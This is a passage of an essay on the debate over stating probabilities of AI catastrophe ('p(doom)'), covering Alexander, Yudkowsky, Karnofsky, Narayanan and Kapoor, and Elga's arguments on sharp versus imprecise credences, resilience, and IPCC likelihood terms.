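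But this doctor guesses only one number and knows the test's accuracy. Nobody has an equally reliable figure to combine with a guess about AI catastrophe. When every step of an estimate is a guess, as in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk, arithmetic can keep the answer consistent with the guesses but can't correct them.

In the comments, James Goulding wrote that if someone told him a computer had a 0.05 probability of failing, he would assume the figure came from a technical manual. Alexander conceded that people should label made-up numbers as made up, and avoid them when false precision would do more harm than the arithmetic would do good. Another reader wanted people who make up a number to test how much their conclusion depends on it. A third thought this requirement would discourage people from using numbers at all, and suggested distrusting only surprising conclusions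 that rest on a probability below 1 in 10,000.

Alexander returned to the subject in 2024 with Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, this time with AI among his examples. He first points out that an expert might call it "very unlikely" that humans will reach Mars by 2050, but reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely. He says speakers can either invent more phrases to tell these cases apart or use percentages, which everyone already understands.

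His next argument answers people who think that stating a probability means claiming knowledge. He gives heads a 50 percent chance for a fair coin, for a coin he suspects is biased in an unknown direction, and for a process he knows nothing about whose outcomes someone has divided into "heads" and "tails". The number describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, and a listener can ask how much evidence supports it.

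The difference in evidence matters as soon as someone tosses the coins. If you know that the biased coin favours one side 80 percent of the time, but not which side, your probability of another head should rise from 50 to 68 percent after a single head. For the fair coin it should stay at 50. Philosophers call a credence resilient when the person who holds it expects new evidence or further thought to change it little. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa would have given 50 percent both to a fair coin and to a fight between the world's best boxer and its best wrestler. *The reluctance to give probabilities* (2008) notes that most people are more comfortable giving the figure for the coin, and resilience helps to explain why. Alexander's advice to ask works in conversation but is less help to someone who reads "10 percent" in a headline.

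Alexander then points to Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. If they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17 percent, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using that figure than by using a random one. He suggests that anyone who denies that it is really a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and treat it in exactly the same way. His own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20 percent. However, the reason to trust the 17 percent is Samotsvety's record on questions that have resolved, and there is no such record to support the 20 percent.

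He also rejects the charge that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He says that citing the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent estimate for an AI catastrophe is like citing climatologists' belief in global warming, because the listener learns that an informed person finds certain arguments convincing. But climatologists largely agree with one another, whereas the AI researchers in the survey that Kauk reused mostly gave answers ranging from 0 to 70 percent, so one expert's figure is a good reason to read that expert's arguments but a weaker reason to adopt the figure.

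Finally, Alexander considers the objection that AI is too poorly understood for any estimate. He replies that someone with no knowledge at all should say 50 percent, and that people who find this absurd must know something, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world. A podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, singles out the 50 percent starting point for attack. That figure does depend on how one divides the possibilities. Complete ignorance gives 50 percent if the outcomes are "AI destroys humanity" and "it does not", but 33 percent if they are "AI destroys humanity", "something else does" and "humanity survives". Alexander can give up the starting point and keep his conclusion, because people who call 50 percent absurdly high have an opinion about the probability and can at least say what they would find less absurd.

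### Dissent within the community

Yudkowsky himself had argued against made-up numbers years earlier, in *When (Not) To Use Probabilities* (2008). The essay responded to a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that was about to start up. The speaker gave a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 that the papers showing the machine to be safe contained an error, and at least 1 in 1,000 that the machine would destroy the world if there was an error. Multiplied, these give at least one in a million.

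Yudkowsky would have accepted the argument that the safety papers might be wrong. He objected that the figures made it sound authoritative. They also made it seem that another physics paper could settle the matter, when the speaker could have made the same guesses about that paper. "Numbers should come from numbers", he wrote, and people with only a vague feeling of uncertainty may do better to leave it as a feeling. Someone trying to catch a ball doesn't work out a probability for each place it might land. He later wrote an essay against p(doom).

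Hanson disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that most reasoning about society doesn't start from numbers, so Yudkowsky's rule would forbid using numbers almost everywhere. He advised making up a number and revising it readily when it didn't fit one's other numbers, because having to choose one helps people find their own errors. Another commenter thought it was better to guess the two parts of the collider estimate and multiply them than to guess the answer directly.

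Yudkowsky had already admitted to an inconsistency. A lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider did, yet he did not think he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only about once. One reader used this to construct an argument similar to a Dutch book. The reader imagined a second machine that picks one of those million statements at random and destroys the world if it is false. Yudkowsky should prefer the lottery to this second machine, because he expects more than one of the statements to be false. But he would also rather stake the world on any single statement than on the lottery, so a series of swaps, each of which he would welcome, would take him from the lottery to the second machine. Yudkowsky had said in the essay that he would live with the inconsistency until he could fix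 it in a way that made him more accurate.

His ball-catching example weakens his argument when applied to AI. Players can trust their instincts because they have caught thousands of balls and seen at once when they missed. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophe, so an unspoken feeling about it is based on no more practice than a stated number.

Karnofsky objected to how people use rough numbers. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he criticised donors who multiply guessed probabilities by guessed benefits and give to whatever scores highest. Some had told GiveWell that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because saving humanity is worth so much that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

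He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the second. The website BeerAdvocate ranks beers on the same principle, adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for a more general case. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action is around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates the value of a new action at X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

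X / (1 + s²).

When the claim X is 10 and its error s is 1, the best estimate is 5. When s is also 10, so that the true value could easily be zero, the estimate falls to about 0.1. If the error always grows in step with the claim, a claim of 1,000 deserves even less weight than a claim of 10. Karnofsky used this reasoning to resist Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money by threatening a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

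*Error adjusted expected value* (2011), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophy, et cetera, argued that an estimate that some future technology has an "X% probability" of destroying the world should count for much less than an equal but well-established probability of an asteroid strike. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* gave this warning some support. It reported serious faults that GiveWell had found in a leading source of figures on how much good aid does per dollar.

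Ord accepted that rough estimates need adjusting, but argued that people should therefore calculate expected value properly rather than abandon it. He also denied that the bell curve suited extreme cases like Pascal's mugging. Assuming a bell curve nearly settles such cases in advance, because it makes extreme values almost impossible. Another commenter, Jonah Sinick, argued that projects can differ in value by factors of thousands and that intuition alone often misses such differences. Amodei sided with Karnofsky, and found the language of expected value "dangerously seductive" because people seem to forget the caveats once the numbers are written down.

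Karnofsky's argument is compatible with stating a credence, because the adjustment he describes produces one. Suppose a model of how AI might escape human control gives 50 percent, while experience with earlier technologies suggests less than 1 percent. A person's credence should fall between the two, closer to whichever figure has better support. Readers need to know whether a published number is the model's output or the author's belief after the adjustment.

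By the time he wrote *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky had become an enthusiastic advocate of stating probabilities, though he still thought the practice had a limited track record. He warned about what he calls modesty probabilities, where people who feel that something is almost impossible may still give it 1 or 10 percent because they don't trust themselves to be more confident than that. Two people can therefore both put AI catastrophe at 10 percent, one because specific arguments persuaded them and the other because they hesitate to go lower.

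## The case against giving any number

Critics of p(doom) make three claims that are easy to confuse: the figure is unreliable, governments should not base policy on it, and people should not state it at all. A person can accept one of these and reject the others. Geoffrey Hinton calls his own estimate a guess but keeps giving it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, tell governments to disregard such figures but don't ask forecasters to stop publishing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AI will very probably kill everyone, but he wants people to stop exchanging such estimates.

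### Why the number is unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stating a probability doesn't by itself give others a reason to believe it. If two academics announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, for example, nobody would believe them without seeing their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right: count similar past cases, derive the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

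Insurers price a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by about 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to match with earlier ones. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

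Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that forecasters often have to work without a clear reference class. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, gives the example of nuclear war. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and the analyst James Acton compares forecasting their next use to forecasting the 2024 US election from the results of elections before 1804. Acton still thinks it is worth trying, partly because it makes people ask how particular events, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the risk.

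Metaculus also did well on the invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021 its users together gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade before 2023, and on 11 February their figure jumped to 70 percent. Two days earlier, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only a long record of similar events can support a probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't. They call uniqueness a matter of degree and largely agree with Scott Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. Forecasters of human extinction have much less to go on than the people forecasting the invasion, who could watch Russian troops gather, knew that Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, and had a deadline about a year away.

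A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, help show how big an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Together, these let researchers estimate the probability of a disaster nobody has seen.

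Attempts to do the same for AI rest on much weaker assumptions. Several researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Even a correct estimate would only help predict when such AI might arrive, not whether people could control it. Hickman answers that a government has to divide its money between asteroids, climate change and AI, even though it has good physics only for asteroids. That is a reason to make some estimate for AI, but it doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

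That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1 percent. The participants mostly explained their answers with stories, such as one in which an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

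The Cosmos Institute compares AI researchers to a roomful of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1 to 99 percent. Nobody should rely on just one of those doctors, but a patient who heard all their estimates would hardly conclude that the heart was healthy. Disagreement that wide would also suggest incompetence among cardiologists, who have treated many earlier patients, whereas honest AI researchers could easily disagree that much because they have no earlier extinctions to learn from.

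Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an excellent forecasting record is not a good reason to accept an unexplained figure. If a brilliant election forecaster predicted an alien landing, they say, success with elections would be no reason to believe the prediction. A long record also might not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. By their calculation, it could take around a hundred million forecasts, judged by the logarithmic score, to show that a forecaster who never goes below 1 percent is worse than one who does.

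People disagree less about the quality of the number than the tone of the debate suggests. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and objects that the New York Times once called it a "statistic" when nobody has measured or calculated anything. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's 10 percent estimate as "not grounded on science".

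Hinton had conceded almost as much a month earlier, in the CNN interview in which he called such estimates wild guesses. According to Axios, he said that people who give them are "just giving you their gut feeling". That applies to his own estimate of 10 to 20 percent too. In a BBC interview, he called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

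The argument about reliability therefore largely holds. Nobody has a method that can show 10 percent to be right and 3 percent wrong. But the critics do treat some guesses as better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who gives the tournament's results some weight should prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts', because trained forecasters have done better than subject experts in past research. There would be no reason for that preference if the figures contained no information about the risk.

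### Why governments should not act on it

Governments have to explain the probabilities they act on because they can force people to comply. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. The ban would burden companies and users, and if they asked why, "experts have a feeling of about 10 percent" would give them nothing to examine or dispute.

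This seems right, but it counts against unexplained words just as much as unexplained numbers. A minister who justified the same rule by saying that experts see "a serious risk" would have explained even less. The principle requires a government to give reasons for a rule, which it can do with or without stating a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods with their figures, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so, but they think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply average the answers of many AI researchers.

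Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what happens when officials put a rough probability into a cost-benefit calculation. If a disaster would kill 8 billion people, a probability of 1 percent means 80 million expected deaths, and 0.01 percent means 800,000. An official who believed the higher figure might reasonably consider halting AI development. Some people also count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, which leads to the argument, rejected by Karnofsky, that almost any probability is enough to justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe.

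A rough figure is dangerous only if a better one could change the decision, as with the Bay of Pigs and perhaps with a halt to AI development. But a government that would spend a few billion dollars on precautions to avoid 800,000 expected deaths doesn't need to settle which estimate is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The commenter also asked why policies should have to work well if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

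Hickman makes a similar point with two questions. If restrictions would increase the risk, by how much? And if good policies suit a range of estimates, what range? The essay hints at an answer when it expresses surprise that Lina Khan considered herself an optimist at 15 percent, and remarks that this is about a thousand times more than it would call techno-optimism. That puts the essay's own threshold for optimism near 0.015 percent. The threshold isn't a forecast, but it shows that the essay also treats a number as a useful way to say roughly how small a risk is.

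Their defence is that only people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of justifying their estimates. The essay therefore discusses only the biases that could push estimates up. People may go into AI research because they already believe AI can change the world. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. The authors acknowledge that other biases could push estimates down, but find them less persuasive.

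This is defensible as a rule about who has to persuade whom, but a society could also choose the opposite rule. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a new medicine is safe enough before they sell it. A burden of proof determines what a government should do when neither side can prove its case. It doesn't make the risk any smaller, so a government that leaves AI alone because the case against it is unproven is still taking that risk.

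So the objection to using these estimates in policy holds only in a narrower form. Officials should not treat 10 percent as an actuarial figure, and they should prefer measures whose value doesn't depend on the exact probability. But they can't reject the high estimates as baseless and then act on a low one, which has no better basis.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Hickman partly agree on what governments could use instead. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, if the questions are meaningful. They agree with the 96 percent chance that over 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but think it means little because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Hickman thinks that policymakers benefit most from identifying the events that might lead to a catastrophe, and that the exact distribution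 of p(doom) estimates matters less.

### Why people should stop saying it

Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026 prompted many objections to publicly stating probabilities of AI catastrophe. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that stating a probability implies expertise. When most non-technical people hear "10 percent" from someone who leads alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate, but no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

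Valentine (2026) raises the same concern on LessWrong in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*. In that community, according to Valentine, "a 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone" means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Other people mostly encounter experts' probabilities in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, which come from some established procedure. Valentine compares the AI researcher to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05 percent chance of going bust and later admits to guessing. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the figure.

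The adviser could have avoided the trouble by labeling the number, as Hinton did on CNN. Scott Alexander accepted that remedy for made-up numbers. The complaint is a reason to give no number only if others tend to leave out the label when they repeat the number.

Shendruk and Huang also object to the effect of the warnings. Shendruk argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and cites a database of over 1,600 AI incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. Huang, whose company sells chips to the AI industry, told the podcaster Ezra Klein that alarming predictions are "hurtful" because fear of losing their jobs to AI could keep young people from going to college. Neither complaint has much to do with numbers, since "AI could kill us all" would distract or frighten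 people just as much without a percentage.

The economist Tim Harford sees the number itself as the distraction. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks whether the "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't thought about what form the computing would take. Much of it was going to happen on laptops and game consoles, which the company didn't make. Harford thinks the planners should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

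The planners' mistake was to ask the wrong question, and they could have made the same mistake without using numbers. A science-fiction writer could have described the laptop to them, but they would still have needed some idea of how likely it was before building a factory. Harford's objection to conversations that stop at the number is stronger. A regulator who hears only "ten percent" can't tell whether to worry about engineered viruses or about AI systems that resist being shut down, and the two require different rules.

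Harford also complains that AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Anyone who worries that AI gets too much attention needs some way to compare these risks, and his own article shows how numbers can help. He cites a project that uses AI systems to forecast disasters. It puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for a catastrophe from any cause.

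Hinton answered Huang in October, telling the Guardian that he was not making a specific prediction and only wanted to point to a serious risk (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

His comparison depends on the number. People board buses every day knowing there is some chance of a crash, and they would stay off only if that chance were far above usual. So even a wild guess is useful here for conveying that the risk is far greater than that of an ordinary bus ride. The comparison is less helpful on policy, because a passenger can easily wait for the next bus and is deciding for only one person.

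### Yudkowsky's objections from the other side

Shendruk lists Yudkowsky's p(doom) as above 95 percent, so Yudkowsky is hardly trying to play down the danger. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces the thread in which he explained his objections. He wrote that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for the arrival of advanced AI, and that they invented p(doom) just when they seemed to be listening.

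He wants estimates that depend on what people do. Suppose Ana gives extinction a 45 percent chance without a treaty to limit AI and 5 percent with one, and thinks a treaty has a 50 percent chance of happening. Ben gives extinction a 25 percent chance either way, because he thinks no treaty would work. Both have a p(doom) of 25 percent, but only Ana has a reason to campaign for the treaty. Ana and Ben also illustrate another of his objections, that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how the world works.

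A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related difficulty. One can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, then work out how much a deflection mission would reduce that risk. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway so that they can sell them.

These objections count against giving a single number, but giving several can meet them. A campaigner can learn what the treaty is worth from Ana's 45 and 5 percent, but not from her 25 percent. In a reply to Yudkowsky's thread, someone who thinks constantly about how to prevent AI from taking over says that estimates under particular conditions are the most useful in practice, but that it would be "crazy" never to give an overall one.

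Yudkowsky also dislikes how giving a number affects a person's thinking. He regards these figures as rough log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. He writes that a mind may do itself violence by forcing its intuitions into that form, and he doesn't force his own. A single percentage can hide how rough the estimate is. Someone who gives odds of 1 to 9, or 10 percent, and might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction could have said anything from about 1 to 53 percent.

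Another participant traced the p(doom) habit to Yudkowsky's own essay *Death with Dignity*, which described humanity's chances of success in log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about changing those odds and never tried to give an absolute number.

One commenter had often seen Yudkowsky object to putting numbers on beliefs, but had never found a longer defence of this position that addressed the obvious advantages of numbers, such as being able to check them against each other. Hickman accidentally illustrates this advantage with an imagined sceptic who puts the risk from AI at about one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. These estimates are inconsistent, because 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, already ten times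 the sceptic's total.

Yudkowsky's remaining complaints concern the people who use the number. He doubts that most of them can express it meaningfully, because they have had no training in calibration or prediction markets. He also thinks it serves socially as a "weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think about the underlying questions without pressure. A commenter who shared his dislike had seen people with a high p(doom) advise others to ignore anyone with a low one, and people with a low p(doom) do the reverse. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, refused to give an interviewer a figure because he was not particularly confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers falsely implies that they matter more than they do.

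These are good reasons not to ask people for their p(doom) at parties, or to judge them by their answers. They are weaker objections to an estimate published with reasons by someone who has thought about the question for years.

Yudkowsky suggests asking people for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, rather than for their p(doom). Their answers would reveal much more about how they think AI works, and would immediately show the difference between Ana and Ben.

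Several readers found Yudkowsky's question harder to answer than the one it replaces. One wanted to know whose policy he meant, since the United Nations, the US government and the heads of the leading AI companies could all do different things. Another objected that every policy leaves some chance of extinction, and asked whether he meant one that would reduce it to 50, 10, 1 or 0 percent. A third thought this objection was pedantic. If someone says that a door needs a new hinge, nobody asks for the probability that the hinge will work. But people have far more experience with repairing doors than with preventing extinction from AI, and a government choosing between a costly treaty and a cheap safety rule would want to know how much risk each leaves.

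## Ranges and agreed words in place of a single figure

People who don't want to name one figure for the risk of AI catastrophe can still say more than "a serious risk". *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* argues that most people should say something like "somewhere between X and Y%", since they have no well-calibrated belief about a more exact figure. It also favors a range over words such as "very unlikely", because percentages give people common units. Climate scientists have instead agreed on a list of words with published meanings.

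### Imprecise probability

A range may just be a cautious way to report an exact credence, but some philosophers hold that the belief itself can be imprecise, so that only a set or range of probabilities represents it properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have an exact credence. A person with such a belief holds only the opinions that all the members share. If the members' credences in AI catastrophe run from 1 to 40 percent, the person thinks catastrophe is less likely than heads on a fair coin, but has no view on whether it is more or less likely than rolling a six.

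The main motive for giving a range is that scant evidence may not support any particular figure. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls three things from a bag in turn: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to defend 18, 54 or 91 percent as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Greater intelligence or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an exact judgment in such cases can be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Another philosopher, James Joyce, thinks people should keep every credence that their evidence doesn't exclude.

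Conflicting evidence can have the same effect. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses have examined a coin, and one says it favours heads while the other says it favours tails. A single figure of 50 percent would make this coin look like a fair one, but a range would show the difference.

People also seem to treat known and unknown odds differently when they bet. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No exact credence in blue fits both choices, because the first implies that it is below one third and the second implies that it is above. Defenders of imprecise probability say that these people's credence in blue is a range, from zero to two thirds, and that they sensibly prefer bets with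 known odds. Others reply that people just worry that whoever filled the urn is cheating them.

Sometimes a range follows from exact figures. Someone might give a 10 percent chance to a catastrophic cyberattack by AI and a 5 percent chance to an AI-designed pandemic, without knowing how likely the two are to happen together. The probability of at least one is then between 10 percent, if the pandemic would happen only alongside the cyberattack, and 15 percent, if the two could never happen together.

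### Elga's two bets

Elga nevertheless argues that a perfectly rational person would always have exact credences. He imagines offering someone two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and learns nothing about the weather in between. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5.

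If p is the probability of rain, the expected value of A in dollars is 15 − 25p and that of B is 25p − 10.

| Probability of rain | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 45% | +$3.75 | +$1.25 | +$5 |
| 80% | −$5 | +$10 | +$5 |

Bet A is attractive to anyone whose credence in rain is below 60 percent, and Bet B to anyone whose credence is above 40 percent. A person with an exact credence will therefore always accept at least one of them. But someone whose credence is the whole range from 10 to 80 percent has no clear reason to accept either. They could turn down A, then B, and so pass up a certain $5. Elga thinks no rational person would do that.

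Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. The person could bet as if the probability were 45 percent, the midpoint of the range, and pay at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. But evidence that can't justify a credence of exactly 45 percent can hardly justify a maximum price of exactly $45. The person could also narrow the range to fit each choice, so that refusing A leaves a credence of 60 to 80 percent and makes B attractive. But then people could become more confident of rain just by choosing an action, such as putting on a raincoat. Or the person could refuse A and resolve to accept B. Elga objects that B pays the same whether or not the person has refused A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

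In his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that his argument fails against one rule, which tells people to judge each option by its lowest expected value anywhere in their range. A person who has refused bet A would also refuse bet B, because B alone has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, and would end up with nothing. A person who has accepted A would also accept B, because stopping at A has a lowest expected value of −$5, while adding B guarantees a gain of $5. Someone who foresees these choices accepts both bets, since accepting A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to zero. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves that people who follow this rule and can predict their own later choices will never refuse both bets, whatever their range.

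A drawback of this caution is that it can require people to pay to avoid information. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White can illustrate this. Someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50 percent, so a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth $2.50. Now suppose that after the toss you see the claim facing up. The coin shows heads only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads now covers the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. The same happens if you see the denial. Either way, the bet might now be worth −$10, so under the cautious rule you must refuse it. You would therefore do better to pay up to $2.50 not to look.

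Other critics deny that refusing both bets is irrational. Levi accepted that a rational person might do it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people with imprecise credences can make a reasonable series of decisions. Chandler points out that the person is offered the bets one at a time, so they never choose between taking both and taking neither.

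Elga's argument shows that anyone with an imprecise credence needs a rule for acting on it, and that the available rules have drawbacks. It supports stating a p(doom) less than it may seem to, because Elga allows that two people with the same evidence could rationally have different exact credences. Even if he is right that credences should be exact, one person could put AI catastrophe at 1 percent and the other at 40 percent.

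Effective altruists still argue about whether credences should be precise, because imprecise ones can undermine the case for any particular action. In July 2026, a forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, endorsed his conclusion. Its author was answering the argument that people who want to help everyone impartially can never justify preferring one action to another, because they are unaware of too many of the possible consequences. That argument relies on imprecise probabilities.

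A range of 0 to 100 percent has the further drawback that no evidence can change it. Suppose new evidence is four times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone with a range of 1 to 40 percent should update each end separately, which gives about 4 to 73 percent. Someone who expresses "nobody can know" as 0 to 100 percent will still have 0 to 100 percent, however much evidence comes in.

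### A single figure with its resilience

Gregory Lewis, a writer on effective altruism, wants people to keep the exact figure and add how resilient it is, meaning how little they expect it to change. In his example, someone estimates off the top of their head that there is a 12 percent chance the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. They might say "10 percent" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid seeming too sure. Lewis objects that this discards information, and that anyone who uses the rounded figure in a further calculation starts with a number a sixth too low. Adding "roughly" doesn't help much, since listeners can't tell how rough the speaker means.

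Lewis would rather say "12 percent, but if I spent another five hours on this I'd expect to move by 6 points". Another version is to guess what a better forecaster would say, for example that the median superforecaster's estimate would almost certainly be between 0 and 45 percent. Both suit AI catastrophe because neither requires anyone to find out the right probability. Lewis admits that the extra words are often a waste of time. For example, a person going into town can just say they will be back in a quarter of an hour.

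Carla can expect her credence to change a lot without expecting it to rise on average. If it is 10 percent now, the figures she might reach after a month of study should also average 10 percent, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If they average more, she should raise her credence now. For example, she might think she has a one-in-four chance of ending up at 31 percent and a three-in-four chance of ending up at 3 percent. The average is 0.25 × 31 + 0.75 × 3 = 10, so her present figure is consistent with what she expects to learn.

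Suppose Carla tells a minister "10 percent, and I expect my estimate to change a lot", while Dev says "somewhere from 1 to 40 percent". If the minister would adopt a safety rule at any risk above 5 percent, Carla's answer supports the rule and Dev's leaves the question open. If the minister would halt AI development only above 30 percent, Carla's answer counts against a halt for now but suggests that more research could change the decision. Dev's answer leaves this question open too, and the minister can't tell from it whether research would help.

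The minister might also try to turn Dev's range of 1 to 40 percent into one figure. The midpoint is 20.5 percent, but averaging the two ends as log-odds gives about 8 percent, so two officials could infer very different risks from the same answer. The range is also ambiguous. Dev may have no exact credence, may be reporting what various experts think, or may mean 1 percent with good regulation and 40 percent without it.

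Carla's answer has a weakness too, since "a lot" is as vague as "a serious risk". She could fix this by saying "10 percent, and a month of study would probably leave me somewhere between 3 and 30", which gives the minister both a figure to act on and a range. If Dev really has no exact credence, he can't do the same, and his range is the more honest answer.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has its authors keep likelihood separate from confidence, as American intelligence analysts must. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, give the likelihood terms these meanings:

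| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of these ranges overlap, unlike the separate bands that American intelligence analysts use. Anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely", so an author who writes "unlikely" hasn't ruled out a probability close to zero.

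The IPCC expresses confidence in five levels, from "very low" to "very high", without percentages. The level depends on whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, how consistent it is, and how much the experts agree. A scientist can therefore have very high confidence in a low probability, such as the 1 in 36 chance of rolling two sixes. Confidence is close to resilience, since people seldom expect to revise a well-founded estimate by much, but an IPCC confidence level doesn't indicate how much they might revise it.

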